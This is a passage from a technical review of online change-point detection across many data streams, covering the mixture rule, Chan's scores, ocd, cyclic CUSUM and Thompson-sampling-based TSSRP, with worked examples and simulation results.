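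The operator does not need to know the size of the shift, because the rule uses the size that best fits the data. For an upward shift, this makes ℓ equal to z²/2, where z is the sum of the stream's readings since the starting time divided by the square root of their number. The operator still has to choose p₀, but a rough guess is usually adequate. To protect against a bad guess, Xie and Siegmund suggest running two versions in parallel with different values of p₀. With 400 streams, one of which shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, versions with p₀ = 0.02 and 0.33 together took 17.8 readings to detect the shift, compared with 23.3 for a single version with p₀ = 0.1.

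Chan's detectability scores discount weak evidence more heavily. Each stream with a positive z contributes

log[1 + p₀(λe^(z²/4) − 1)], with λ = 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.83.

The exponent is z²/4 instead of z²/2 because it is based on the smallest excess of high values that would stand out from chance. Among K unaffected streams, the proportion with a value above z is roughly e^(−z²/2), and it fluctuates by about e^(−z²/4)/√K. An excess smaller than this fluctuation is undetectable, so Chan tests for an excess of that size, which also suggests setting p₀ near 1/√K. With p₀ = 0.01, a stream at z = 6 counts 64 times as much as one at z = 3 under Chan's scores, but only 21 times as much under the mixture rule.

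The table gives average delays from Chan's simulation of 10,000 streams, with p₀ = 0.01 for the scores. The delays include the first reading after the change, so the minimum is 1.0.

| Affected streams | Largest CUSUM | Sum of CUSUMs | Detectability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7 | 246.5 | 37.7 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 46.7 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

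The maximum rule beats the other two only when a single stream changes, and even then it needs just five fewer readings than the scores. An operator who isn't sure a fault will show up in exactly one stream loses little by using the scores.

Chan also proves how the minimum delay depends on the number of affected streams, m, as K grows. When m is below about log γ, the delay is roughly proportional to (log γ)/m, as in the classical theory. When m is between log γ and √(K log γ), the delay grows with log K, and when m is larger, the change is detectable almost immediately. For K = 10,000 and γ = 1,000,000, the two boundaries are about 14 and 370 streams, ignoring constants.

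### Small shifts and short memories

The mixture rule and Chan's scores have no simple update like CUSUM's, because each possible starting time for the shift gives a different total. In practice researchers limit the calculation to a window, often the last 200 readings. A shift that needs more than 200 readings to show up can go unnoticed for a very long time.

*High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection* (Chen, Wang and Samworth, 2020) avoids the window with an algorithm called ocd. The algorithm runs CUSUMs for several sizes of shift on every stream, and uses each one to estimate how long ago the change began. For each estimate, it sums the readings of every other stream over that period and standardizes the sums. It then adds the squares of all these sums to detect dense changes, and the squares of only those that are at least √(2 log K) in absolute value to detect sparse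 ones. This cutoff is 4.3 for 10,000 streams, about the size of the largest of 10,000 standard Gaussian values. The algorithm raises an alarm when the largest single CUSUM, the sparse total or the dense total crosses its own threshold.

In simulations with 100 streams and a total information of 0.5 per reading, the single CUSUM usually crossed its threshold first when one stream changed, the sparse total usually did when ten changed, and the dense total usually did when all changed. The average delay was 39 readings with one changed stream, 50 with ten and 73 with all 100. Chen and colleagues' theoretical bound also grows with the number of affected streams, up to about √K streams, and then levels off.

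The advantage of ocd over windowed methods is largest for small shifts. With 2,000 streams, five of them affected, and a total information of 0.03 per reading, ocd took 851 readings on average to detect the change. Mei's sum took 1,385, Chan's scores 3,857 and the mixture rule 4,459. Even an operator who knew the exact shift would have needed about 270 readings, more than the window holds.

The drawback of ocd is that it can need a lot of memory. In the worst case, it stores K² numbers for each size of shift, or about three billion in all for 10,000 streams, though it usually needs far fewer. Moen (2025), in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*, tests only a sparse set of possible starting times for a change, spaced more widely the further back they lie. After a million readings there are at most 41 of these times, so the operator can check for changes that began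 long ago while storing only about 41 running totals per stream. The method loses some power because a change may start between two of the tested times, but in Moen's simulations it performed comparably to the leading alternatives.

### An unknown shift in every stream

Not knowing which single stream changed costs log K. Not knowing anything about the shift can cost far more. Suppose that all K means may change, each by an unknown amount. For any detector with an average run length of at least γ, the worst case over possible shifts of I × (Lorden's delay) is then at least

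log γ + (K/2) log log γ + O(1),

where O(1) stays bounded as γ grows, and I is the total information per reading. Roughly speaking, estimating one mean from n readings costs (log n)/2 in evidence. There are K means to estimate, and the number of readings available is proportional to log γ.

Halme and Koivunen point out that the second term can exceed the first. For K = 100 and γ = 1,000, the first term is 6.9 and the second is about 97, while log K is only 4.6. The first term exceeds the second only when γ is above 10^122, so a first-order optimal procedure for this problem could have a delay many times (log γ)/I at any run length an operator would use.

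The two-term formula is not a usable prediction either, because the O(1) term can be large when K is large. At γ = 5,000 and I = 0.5, the two terms imply a delay of about 230 readings for 100 streams, but ocd took 74 in Chen and colleagues' simulation of changes affecting all 100. The comparison is loose, since the bound concerns the worst shift and the simulation averages over random ones. But the bound also holds only in the limit where K is fixed and the number of readings grows, and here there were fewer readings than streams. The formulas show which kinds of ignorance lengthen detection delay most, but the operator has to simulate to find actual thresholds and delays at these settings.

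### Six methods compared

Halme and Koivunen ran such a simulation with 100 Gaussian streams, of which 1, 25, 50 or 100 changed at the 100th reading. They scaled the shifts so that the total information was always 0.5 per reading. A single affected stream shifted by one standard deviation, while 100 affected streams each shifted by about a tenth of one. An operator who knew the shift exactly would have had the same delay in every case, so any differences in delay came from how each method handled an unknown shift. The average run length was about 1,000.

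Three of the methods were the mixture rule, Chan's scores and ocd. The fourth was the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) procedure, which fits a separate shift to every stream without filtering any out. The other two were versions of CUSUM that estimate the shift from a window of recent readings and treat the estimate as the true value. One used the plain average of each stream, and the other used the James-Stein estimator, which shrinks all the averages toward zero by a common factor and so reduces their total squared error.

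For the sparsest changes, the mixture rule, Chan's scores and ocd had the shortest delays, but their advantage shrank as more streams changed. The James-Stein version became more competitive as changes became denser, as one would expect, because a common factor reduces noise in every stream but cannot separate one affected stream from 99 unaffected ones. The number of affected streams had little effect on the delays of the GLR procedure and the plain-average version. For both the sparsest and the densest changes, a method suited to the change was substantially faster than GLR.

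The simulated streams were independent, but activations in the same layer are often correlated. Halme and Koivunen note that an operator who knows the baseline correlations can remove them by whitening, which replaces the streams with uncorrelated combinations of them. But whitening can make a sparse change dense, because a shift in one activation shifts every combination that includes it. The maximum rule may then no longer be a good choice.

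## The cost of observing only some streams

An operator who can read only q of the K streams at each step needs both a stopping rule and a sampling rule, which uses the readings so far to choose which q streams to read. The goal is still to minimize detection delay while keeping the average run length at or above γ.

Choosing which streams to observe resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The gambler's early plays remain useful because the machines don't change. In change detection, as Xu, Mei and Moustakides point out in *Optimum Multi-Stream Sequential Change-Point Detection with Sampling Control*, a reading provides information about the change only if it comes from an affected stream after the change.

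The problem of observing only some streams is as old as the optimal theory of change detection. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Discovering Disorder in a Manufacturing Process. I*, considered a target that may appear with equal probability in any one of N directions. The natural application was a radar that can point in only one direction at a time. His formula for the average delay depends on N and on the average time between false alarms. His scheme cycled through the directions, and according to Xu and colleagues it amounted to a repeated CUSUM test, before CUSUM was known to be optimal. The RAND Corporation published an English translation of related work by Shiryaev, *On the theory of random functions and the control of processes* (Shiriaev, Kozak and Selin, 1965), and its summary described radar beam scanning as of particular interest.

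### A lower bound without K

Call each possible set of q streams a choice, and let I(a) be the information per step that choice a provides after the change. Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, prove that for any sampling rule and any stopping rule with an average run length of at least γ, Lorden's delay is at least

(log γ) / (max over a of I(a)) × (1 + o(1)).

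The proof extends Lai's argument for a single stream. Each step adds at most max I(a) to the log-likelihood ratio on average, whatever the operator chooses to read. The probability that the total after n steps exceeds n × max I(a) by any fixed percentage goes to zero as n grows. Making a one-in-γ event likely still requires a total of about log γ, which takes at least about (log γ)/max I(a) steps.

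Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, had derived a similar bound under a different limit on false alarms. They require the probability of an alarm before a fixed time m to be at most α, so log(1/α) replaces log γ in the bound. They infer from the bound that the quickest way to detect a change is to make the most informative choice at every step, as an oracle who knew the post-change distribution would, so the operator should try to find that choice quickly. Veeravalli and colleagues object that the limit does not restrict false alarms after time m. A detector that always raises an alarm at m + 1 satisfies it and has no delay for any later change. They also note that the delay Gopalan and colleagues guarantee for their method is more than 160 times their lower bound.

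When exactly one stream changes, any set that includes it is the most informative choice, and max I(a) is I. The bound is then (log γ)/I, which does not depend on K or q. For a shift of one standard deviation and γ = 1,000,000, it is 28 requests, the same as for an operator who reads only one stream and knows it is the right one. If a sampling rule could reach this bound, reading ten streams out of 10,000 would be as good as reading them all.

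Sampling at random doesn't come close. If the operator picks q streams uniformly at each step, the affected stream is among them with probability q/K, so the average information per step falls from I to Iq/K. The delay becomes roughly

(K/q) × (log γ)/I,

or 28,000 requests in the running example, about 40 minutes of traffic. Reading the streams in strict rotation, with a separate CUSUM for each, has the same drawback. Xu, Mei and Moustakides, in *Second-Order Asymptotically Optimal Change-point Detection Algorithm with Sampling Control*, note that with q = 1 strict rotation multiplies the delay by K.

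### Following one stream at a time

The inefficiency of strict rotation comes from leaving a stream after every reading, even one that looks suspicious. The cyclic CUSUM rule visits the streams in the same fixed order but stays with a stream for as long as the evidence is positive. For q = 1 it works as follows:

1. Start on the first stream with a total of zero.
2. Read the stream and add the log-likelihood ratio of the reading to the total.
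3. If the total has reached log γ, raise the alarm.
4. If the total is zero or below, reset it to zero and move to the next stream, returning to the first after the last.
5. Otherwise, read the same stream again.

Suppose the first stream gives a reading of 0.2. For a shift of one standard deviation, its log-likelihood ratio is −0.3, so the operator moves to the second stream. A reading of 1.1 there starts a new total at 0.6, and the operator stays. The next reading, −0.3, lowers the total to −0.2, and the operator moves to the third stream. On the affected stream, the total usually falls to zero within the first few readings or keeps climbing to the threshold.

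Rules of this kind have appeared several times since Shiryaev's. *A simple and effective scanning rule for a multi-channel system* (Dragalin, 1996) applied Wald's sequential test and CUSUM to the scanning problem. Each visit in the cyclic rule is one Wald test with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of log γ. Ordinary CUSUM repeats this test on a single stream, and the cyclic rule differs only in changing streams between tests.

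The threshold does not need the extra log K that the largest of K CUSUMs needs, because the operator tests only one stream at a time. If all streams have the same baseline and the same possible shift, the total behaves exactly like a single-stream CUSUM before any change, so its average run length is the same. Veeravalli and colleagues show that the guarantee E∞[T] ≥ γ holds for any sampling rule that chooses which stream to read next before seeing the reading. In the gambling interpretation, every bet is fair even if the gamblers switch tables between bets.

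Xu and colleagues prove that the worst-case delay of the cyclic rule exceeds that of a CUSUM on the affected stream by at most C × K, where C depends on the distributions but not on γ. Since this excess stays bounded as γ grows, the rule is second-order optimal. In their simulations with two, three and five streams, the gap between the two delays stayed constant as the average run length increased. On this evidence, observing only some streams seems to add little or no delay.

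The result assumes that the streams are independent, that their distributions before and after the change are known, and that exactly one stream changes. Xu and colleagues take the worst case over the past readings of the affected stream only. If the change comes while the operator is following an unaffected stream whose total has climbed almost to 13.8, the total takes about 28 more readings to fall back to zero.

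The most important condition is that K stays fixed while γ grows, which makes the constant C × K negligible in the limit, however large it is. Xu and colleagues show that the rule is still first-order optimal if K also grows, provided that K/log γ tends to zero. In the running example, K/log γ is about 720.

### How long the search takes

The constant can be calculated for a shift of one standard deviation and q = 1. It depends on the average length of a visit to an unaffected stream and the probability that a visit to the affected stream ends in an alarm.

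After n readings of an unaffected stream, the sum S_n of the log-likelihood ratios is Gaussian with mean −n/2 and variance n. The probability that it is positive is therefore Φ(−√n/2), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. Spitzer's identity, a classical result about random walks, gives the average number of readings until the sum first falls to zero or below:

v = exp(Σ over n ≥ 1 of P(S_n > 0)/n).

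The first four terms of the series are 0.309, 0.120, 0.064 and 0.040. The full series sums to 0.636, so v = e^0.636 ≈ 1.89. About 69% of visits end after a single reading, because any reading below 0.5 has a negative log-likelihood ratio.

On the affected stream the sum drifts upward instead, and the visit leads to an alarm if the sum never returns to zero. The proof by Xu and colleagues uses the standard identity that this probability equals 1 divided by the average time the sum takes to first become positive. The identity follows from the sum's record highs, which are separated by this same time on average. If that average is v readings, a late reading sets a record with probability 1/v. Reversing the order of the readings turns "the last sum is higher than all the earlier ones" into "the sum has stayed above zero throughout", so the two events are equally probable. For the Gaussian shift,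 the walk on the affected stream mirrors the walk on an unaffected one, so the average gap is again 1.89 and the probability of an alarm is 1/1.89 ≈ 0.53.

The operator thus abandons the affected stream on 47% of visits, and then has to go round all the other streams before coming back. If the affected stream is equally likely to be anywhere in the cycle, the operator visits about K/2 others before reaching it for the first time. The average number of failed visits before a successful one is 0.47/0.53 ≈ 0.89, and each failure costs another K visits. The search time is therefore about

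(0.5 + 0.89) × K × 1.89 ≈ 2.6K.

For K = 10,000, the average search takes 26,000 requests, or 38 minutes, compared with 28 requests for (log γ)/I. If the affected stream is last in the cycle, the first pass takes K visits instead of K/2, and the search takes 3.6K, or 36,000 requests. The average search would take no longer than (log γ)/I only if the average run length were at least about 10^5,700 requests.

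Simulations by Xu and Mei (2023), in *Asymptotic optimality theory for active quickest detection with unknown postchange parameters*, provide a rough check on the calculation above. They tested a version of the cyclic rule that also estimates the size of the shift, with an average run length of 50,000 and the affected stream last in the cycle. For a shift of one standard deviation, an operator who knew both the stream and the shift needed 17.2 readings. With ten streams, the calculation adds 3.6 readings for each of the nine others, for a total of about 49. The simulated delay was 60.9 readings, and a higher figure is expected because the rule had to estimate the shift. Strict rotation took 174.7 readings. Between two and ten streams, each additional stream added about 4.8 readings to the cyclic rule's delay, more than a quarter of the 17.2 needed when the stream and shift were known.

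With a budget of q > 1, Xu and colleagues suggest dividing the streams into q equal blocks and running the cyclic rule in each. Because q tests run at once, the threshold rises to log γ + log q. When q = 10, the higher threshold adds only about five readings, while the search time falls tenfold, to about 2,600 requests. The monitor could instead read the q streams with the largest totals, but Xu and colleagues find this harder to analyze because the q tests start and end at different times.

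Smaller shifts lengthen the search because visits to unaffected streams last longer and the operator abandons the affected stream more often. The search takes v(v − 1/2)K/q requests, which approaches K/(qI) for small shifts. When the operator reads all 10,000 streams, not knowing which one is affected adds a delay of about (log K)/I. The table compares this delay with the search time.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average visit to an unaffected stream | Chance that a visit to the affected stream leads to an alarm | (log γ)/I | Added by unknown location, all streams read | Added by unknown location, 10 streams read |
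|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 readings | 0.53 | 28 | 18 | 2,600 (4 minutes) |
| 0.5 | 3.3 readings | 0.31 | 110 | 74 | 9,100 (13 minutes) |
| 0.1 | 14.6 readings | 0.07 | 2,760 | 1,840 | 205,000 (5 hours) |

Not knowing which stream has shifted adds log K, or 9.2, to the evidence needed when the operator sees every stream, and about K/q, or 1,000, when the operator sees only q at a time. Removing half the streams from the list therefore saves less than two readings for a shift of one standard deviation when all streams are visible, but 1,300 requests when the operator can see only ten at a time.

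### Whether a better rule could avoid the search

A better rule than cyclic sampling could shorten the search time, but no rule could eliminate it. The operator has no evidence of the change until they first read the affected stream after the change. If the affected stream is equally likely to be any of the K, that first reading takes at least about K/(2q) steps on average under any sampling rule, or 500 requests in the running example. For a shift of one standard deviation, a better rule could therefore be at most about five times as fast as the cyclic rule, and would still take far longer than 28 requests. The limit is less informative for smaller shifts, because a single reading of the affected stream would rarely be enough to detect them.

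Xu and Mei report a reviewer's similar point that any rule must take some minimum number of readings from each stream before settling on one. They conjecture that no rule can match a CUSUM on the known stream when K is large, but they have no rigorous proof. They also call a general theory of optimality for many streams under a sampling budget an open problem. In their 2026 review of the field, Halme and Koivunen still list sampling under constraints among its three central challenges.

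The search shortens roughly in proportion to the number of affected streams, because the operator comes across one of them sooner. But if those streams shift by different amounts, the cyclic rule may settle on a less informative one. Veeravalli and colleagues simulated ten streams in which two shifted by half a standard deviation and one by a full standard deviation. The weaker streams provide a quarter of the information of the strongest, yet the cyclic rule tends to stay on whichever affected stream it finds first. On average, it was slower to detect the change than their procedure, which uses a window of recent readings to estimate which streams have changed and then reads the most informative of them. Their procedure is one of several adaptive rules designed to make better use of a limited budget. Another is Thompson sampling, which chooses streams at random in proportion to how promising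 they look.

A single fault may also affect several real streams. Xu and Mei simulated a hot-forming process in metalworking with five linked variables, where a shift in one variable causes smaller shifts in others. The first shift was half a standard deviation, and the average run length was 5,000. Random sampling took about 315 readings to detect the change. The cyclic rule took between 134 and 159, depending on where the shift began, and spent more than half of its readings on the variable that triggered the alarm. Five streams require little searching, so this result is better evidence for the benefit of staying on a suspicious stream than for how the rule would perform on 10,000 streams.

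### Skipping observations over time

A budget can also limit the total number of readings instead of the number per step. The operator can then save readings by observing a stream less often while nothing seems wrong. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) studies this for a single stream. It takes Shiryaev's Bayesian problem, in which the change happens with probability ρ at each step, and adds a limit on the average number of readings taken before the change.

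Their rule has two thresholds on the posterior probability p that the change has already happened. Above the upper threshold, the operator raises the alarm. Between the two, the operator takes the next reading and updates p by Bayes' rule. Below the lower threshold, the operator skips the next reading, and p rises only because time has passed and a change may have occurred in the meantime:

p becomes p + (1 − p)ρ.

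When changes are rare, the rule is easier to follow using p/ρ, which is then close to the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. Each skipped request adds about 1 to it. Suppose the lower threshold is 10 on this scale, the statistic has just reached 10, and the next reading is −0.5. The likelihood ratio of that reading for a shift of one standard deviation is 0.37, so the statistic falls to about (1 + 10) × 0.37 ≈ 4. The operator then skips six requests before taking another reading. Stronger evidence of no change lowers the statistic further, so the operator skips more requests.

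Banerjee and Veeravalli show that as the permitted probability of a false alarm goes to zero, with the limit on readings held fixed, the delay approaches that of Shiryaev's rule, which has no such limit. This is because p spends only a short time below the lower threshold after the change before climbing to the upper one. The two-threshold rule isn't always exactly optimal. In one numerical example with ρ = 0.7, the best rule had three thresholds, but they consider such frequent changes impractical. In their simulations, the two-threshold rule cut the readings taken before the change by up to 70% and kept the average delay within 10% of Shiryaev's. It also did much better than skipping readings at random.

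If an operator saved 70% of the readings and used them on other streams, the same budget would cover about 3.3 times as many streams. Covering all 10,000 streams with ten readings per request would require a 1,000-fold increase. To save that much, the operator would have to raise the lower threshold until the pauses lasted on the order of a thousand requests, and a change early in a pause would go unseen until the pause ended.

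## Thompson sampling with Shiryaev-Roberts statistics

The cyclic rule visits the streams in a fixed order and discards the evidence about a stream when it moves on. An operator who kept that evidence could return sooner to streams that had looked suspicious. Thompson sampling, a method for bandit problems, is one way to use that evidence.

Thompson proposed the method in 1933. The gambler keeps a posterior distribution for the average reward of each slot machine, as Guo, Yan and Zhang (2024) explain in *Thompson Sampling-Based Partially Observable Online Change Detection for Exponential Families*. Before each play, the gambler draws one random value from each distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. With a budget of q plays at a time, the gambler plays the q machines with the highest draws.

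Suppose machine A has paid out on 6 of 10 plays and machine B on 1 of 2, and the gambler began by treating all payout rates as equally likely. The posterior means are 0.58 and 0.50, so a gambler who always chose the machine with the higher mean would play A. Thompson sampling would play B 38% of the time, because two plays leave its payout rate very uncertain. With ten times as many plays and the same proportion of payouts on each machine, it would play B only about 20% of the time. Exploration decreases as the gambler learns, without a separate setting to control it.

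In change detection, the unknown is whether each stream has changed. Halme and Koivunen describe applying Thompson sampling directly by choosing a prior for the change points, computing Shiryaev's posterior probability of a change in each stream, and sampling streams according to these probabilities. They caution that the goals differ, because a bandit rule maximizes total reward over many plays, whereas a detector minimizes one delay. It therefore isn't obvious what reward to assign to a single reading, but a large likelihood ratio is a reasonable proxy.

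An operator who has no prior for the change points can use Shiryaev-Roberts statistics instead of the posterior probabilities. Zhang and Mei (2020) developed this idea into the Thompson-Sampling-Shiryaev-Roberts-Pollak (TSSRP) procedure in *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control*.

### The procedure

TSSRP stores two numbers for each stream. R is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, which starts at 0. L, which starts at 1, is now the running product of the likelihood ratios of all the stream's readings, instead of the likelihood ratio of one reading. At each request, the operator does the following:

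1. For each stream, draw a random number u from a prior distribution G and compute the score R + L × u.
2. Read the q streams with the highest scores.
3. For each stream just read, multiply both R + 1 and L by the likelihood ratio of the new reading. The results are the new R and L.
4. For each stream not read, add 1 to R and leave L alone.
5. Add up the r largest values of R. If the sum is at least A, raise the alarm.

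An unread stream gets the ordinary Shiryaev-Roberts update with a likelihood ratio of 1. The update is similar when an operator skips a reading under Banerjee and Veeravalli's two-threshold rule.

The score is the value R would have had if it had started at a random value u instead of 0, as in Pollak's version of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. Every later likelihood ratio would have multiplied that u as well, so R would now be larger by L × u. The draws affect only the choice of streams, because the alarm depends on R alone.

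### Four requests by hand

This example has five streams and a budget of q = 2, and stream 4 shifts by one standard deviation at the second request. The draws are uniform between 0 and 1, and the operator raises an alarm when the r = 2 largest values of R add up to A = 50.

At the first request every R is 0 and every L is 1, so the scores equal the draws. Suppose the draws are 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.7. The operator reads streams 2 and 5 and gets 0.1 and 0.8, whose likelihood ratios are 0.67 and 1.35. These ratios become the two streams' values of R, while R rises to 1 for the other three.

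At the second request, the draws are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Stream 5 has the highest score, 1.35 + 1.35 × 0.5 = 2.02, followed by stream 4 with 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8. Stream 4 gives a reading of 1.4, with a likelihood ratio of 2.46, so its R becomes (1 + 1) × 2.46 = 4.92. Stream 5 gives −0.6, with a likelihood ratio of 0.33, so its R falls to (1.35 + 1) × 0.33 = 0.78.

| Request | Readings | R, stream 1 | R, stream 2 | R, stream 3 | R, stream 4 | R, stream 5 |
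|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stream 2: 0.1; stream 5: 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 2 | Stream 4: 1.4; stream 5: −0.6 | 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 4.92 | 0.78 |
| 3 | Stream 1: 0.0; stream 4: 0.9 | 1.82 | 2.67 | 3 | 8.83 | 1.78 |
| 4 | Stream 3: 0.2; stream 4: 2.1 | 2.82 | 3.67 | 2.96 | 48.7 | 2.78 |

After the fourth request, the two largest values of R add up to 48.7 + 3.67 = 52.4, and the operator raises the alarm. By then the operator has read every stream at least once and has stayed on stream 4 since first reading it. At each of the first three requests, the draws only broke ties between streams with equal R. At the fourth, the operator would have chosen the two streams with the largest R even without the draws.

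### Why the rule explores

No step of the procedure tells the operator to explore. Exploration follows from the 1 that each unread stream gains.

Before any change, the mean of R after t requests is t for every stream, however often the operator has read it. R is exactly t for a stream that has never been read, but for a stream read at every request, rare and very large values account for most of the mean. For a shift of one standard deviation, the median likelihood ratio of a baseline reading is 0.61. After 1,000 requests, a stream read every time usually has an R below 10, compared with 1,000 for a stream never read. Reading an unaffected stream therefore tends to lower its rank, so streams that have waited longer move up.

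An affected stream's log R rises by about 0.5 per reading on average, so its R grows exponentially, while the R of each unread stream grows by only 1 per request.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues plot this pattern for an extension of TSSRP in *Adaptive Partially-Observed Sequential Change Detection and Isolation*. The statistic for a fault that had not occurred grew while no sensor was observing that fault, then dropped sharply when a sensor observed it. The statistic for the fault that occurred at step 100 climbed steeply once sensors were observing it.

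An older rule, the compensated CUSUM, also raises the statistics of unread streams, but by a constant the operator has to choose, whereas the increment of 1 in TSSRP follows from Bayes' rule.

### What Zhang and Mei proved

One of the four theorems Zhang and Mei prove justifies the score as a Bayesian quantity. Suppose a stream changes at each step with probability ρ, and the odds that it had already changed before monitoring began are ρ × u. As ρ goes to zero, the posterior odds that it has changed by now, divided by ρ, converge to R + L × u. If u is random with distribution G, the score has the same distribution as this limit. Guo and colleagues object that the operator is sampling from a limit of the posterior instead of the posterior. For faults that occur about once in a million requests, the two differ very little over the few thousand requests between visits to a stream.

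A more important difference from the bandit problem is that the random draws in TSSRP reflect only uncertainty about the odds at the start. TSSRP assumes the operator knows both distributions exactly, whereas the gambler is uncertain about payout rates. The gambler's draws reflect that uncertainty, and more plays reduce it.

The average run length to false alarm is at least A/K. The proof is the martingale argument that Fellouris and Sokolov used for fully observed streams. Before a change, the total of all K statistics grows by K per request on average, whatever the operator reads, and it is at least A at the alarm. In the five-stream example, the guarantee is only 50/5 = 10 requests. In the running example, guaranteeing an average run length of one million requests takes A = 10 billion. Its logarithm, 23.0, is the same threshold as for the largest of 10,000 fully observed CUSUMs.

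The remaining two theorems concern the sampling rule. The operator eventually visits every stream, because the R of an unread stream keeps growing until its score is among the q highest. Once the operator is reading an affected stream after the change, the operator has a positive probability of never leaving it, because its R tends to grow faster than those of the other streams.

Neither result includes a number of requests. Gopalan and colleagues criticize the analysis because it shows that the rule finds the affected streams after infinite time but doesn't characterize the delay. Zhang and Mei left bounding the delay as an open problem and conjectured that TSSRP is first-order optimal.

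The problem still appears to be open. Halme and Koivunen report no such bound in their April 2026 review. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale, September 2026) again notes that the analysis lacks one, and proves a bound for a different sampling rule. Proving the conjecture would help an operator with 10,000 streams little, because the cyclic rule is already known to be first-order optimal and its search still takes about 2,600 requests in the running example.

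### What the simulations show about the randomization

In the absence of a delay bound, the main evidence for TSSRP is simulation. Zhang and Mei simulated 100 streams with a budget of ten, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations and an average run length of 1,000. With one affected stream, the average delays were as follows:

| Rule | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|
| TSSRP with a correct prior | 12.2 |
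| TSSRP with a uniform prior | 18.8 |
| TSSRP with no randomization | 19.4 |
| Compensated CUSUM | 36 or more |
| Lower bound for a single known stream, (log γ)/I | 6.1 |

TSSRP took about half as long as the compensated CUSUM, even with no useful prior. The cyclic rule's expected delay at these settings is about 20 steps, the sum of about 14 from its search-time formula and the lower bound of 6. TSSRP's delay is about the same. The cyclic rule's figure is calculated rather than simulated, but the match suggests that most of TSSRP's delay also comes from searching.

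The benefit here came from the information in the prior, and randomization contributed almost nothing. Removing randomization lengthened the delay by 0.6 steps, while replacing the uniform prior with a correct one shortened it by 6.6 steps.

Randomization mattered more in simulations where the true shift was larger than the assumed one. The delay was 8.6 steps with randomization and 12.8 without. The theorems don't explain this gap, since they assume that the operator knows the size of the shift. The gap is still the best evidence for randomizing, because an operator watching for an unknown bug will rarely guess that size correctly.

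In a long-running service, however, the draws soon have almost no effect on the score. They enter it only through L, which shrinks with every baseline reading, by a typical factor of 0.61 for a shift of one standard deviation. In the running example, the change comes at noon on the first day, after the operator has read each stream about 500 times. L is then typically around e^(−250), or 10^(−109), so L × u is negligible compared with R under any reasonable prior. The affected stream's L would need roughly another 500 readings to recover, and R would have triggered the alarm long before then.

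Likewise, if an operator gave trusted probes a more favorable prior, the advantage would fade within a few dozen readings of each probe. Restarting the procedure resets L to 1 and restores the prior's effect for a while, but it also discards the evidence in R. For late changes, TSSRP in practice reads the q streams with the largest R.

### Alarms caused by waiting

The increment of 1 that drives exploration can also cause false alarms. If the operator has never read a stream, its R equals the number of requests so far. If many streams are still unread, the r largest values of R can reach the threshold without any evidence of a change.

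Suppose K = 10,000, q = 10 and r = 10, and the operator sets A = 10,000. By the 1,000th request the operator has taken 10,000 readings, but at about 1.9 readings per visit, these cover only about half of the streams. Each unread stream has R = 1,000, and ten of them are enough to reach A, so the alarm will come by the 1,000th request whatever the readings are. Zhang and Mei's simulation had only ten streams for each available reading, so a first pass took about 15 steps and this effect was small.

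The guarantee of A/K rules out such a low threshold for any useful run length, because here A/K is only one request. A guaranteed average run length of one million requests requires A = 10 billion. At that threshold, waiting alone cannot trigger an alarm, because ten waiting streams add up to only tens of thousands. The danger is in reusing the single-stream threshold, A = γ, or a threshold tuned on a small system.

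Raising A adds fewer readings than it might seem to, because the affected stream's R grows before the operator first reads it. Suppose the first reading comes after 2,000 requests, when R is already 2,000. The logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6, so the readings need to raise log R by only 23.0 − 7.6 = 15.4, which takes about 31 readings for a shift of one standard deviation. By the same formula, an operator who knew which stream was affected would need about 28. The early growth in R therefore cancels most of the log K penalty for not knowing where the change is.

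The operator still has to search the streams under TSSRP. A first pass over 10,000 streams takes about 1,900 requests in any order, though TSSRP can shorten later passes a little because a stream that narrowly drops out of the monitored set soon returns.

### Learning the shift and using correlations

TSSRP requires the post-change distribution to compute its likelihood ratios, and it treats the streams as independent. Guo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the shift is known. They also point out that treating correlated streams as independent wastes information, because readings from some streams can help estimate the values of others.

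*Partially Observable Online Change Detection via Smooth-Sparse Decomposition* (2020) is an early alternative that models the data as background patterns plus a few abnormal patterns. It uses the readings to estimate how strongly each pattern is present, then ranks the variables with a simplified form of Thompson sampling and observes the highest-ranked ones. Under limiting conditions, when nothing has changed and there is no background pattern, the rule selects among all the variables at random.

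Guo and colleagues extend this approach from Gaussian data to the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Poisson and the binomial. They fit the normal and abnormal patterns to the distribution's parameters rather than directly to the data, using a Bayesian method that favors a small number of abnormal patterns. The test statistic serves as the reward in a bandit problem, and Thompson sampling chooses the variables that look most anomalous. This version would suit counts and proportions, such as the number of refusals in a batch of requests, which a Gaussian model can fit poorly. However, the operator has to specify the possible abnormal patterns in advance.

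In *FAST*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared this family of methods with a detector they developed that uses upper confidence bounds. Their detector, also called FAST, observes the locations that would be most informative under an optimistic estimate of the change. They simulated changes in curves, with budgets ranging from 4 of 20 locations to 25 of 500, and set every method to an average run length of 200. The Thompson-sampling detector was slower than FAST to detect the changes. Liu and colleagues suggest that random draws from the posterior spread the readings too widely just after the change.

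They found the same ordering in satellite images of the 2021 Dixie Fire in California, where each method could observe ten points per image on a 56-by-73 grid. FAST raised an alarm at the 19th image after the heat became detectable, as early as an oracle given the change in advance. These results are a weak test of Thompson sampling itself, because the competing detectors also used different statistics. The results don't test TSSRP, whose draws have much less influence on what the operator reads.

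### Several known failure modes

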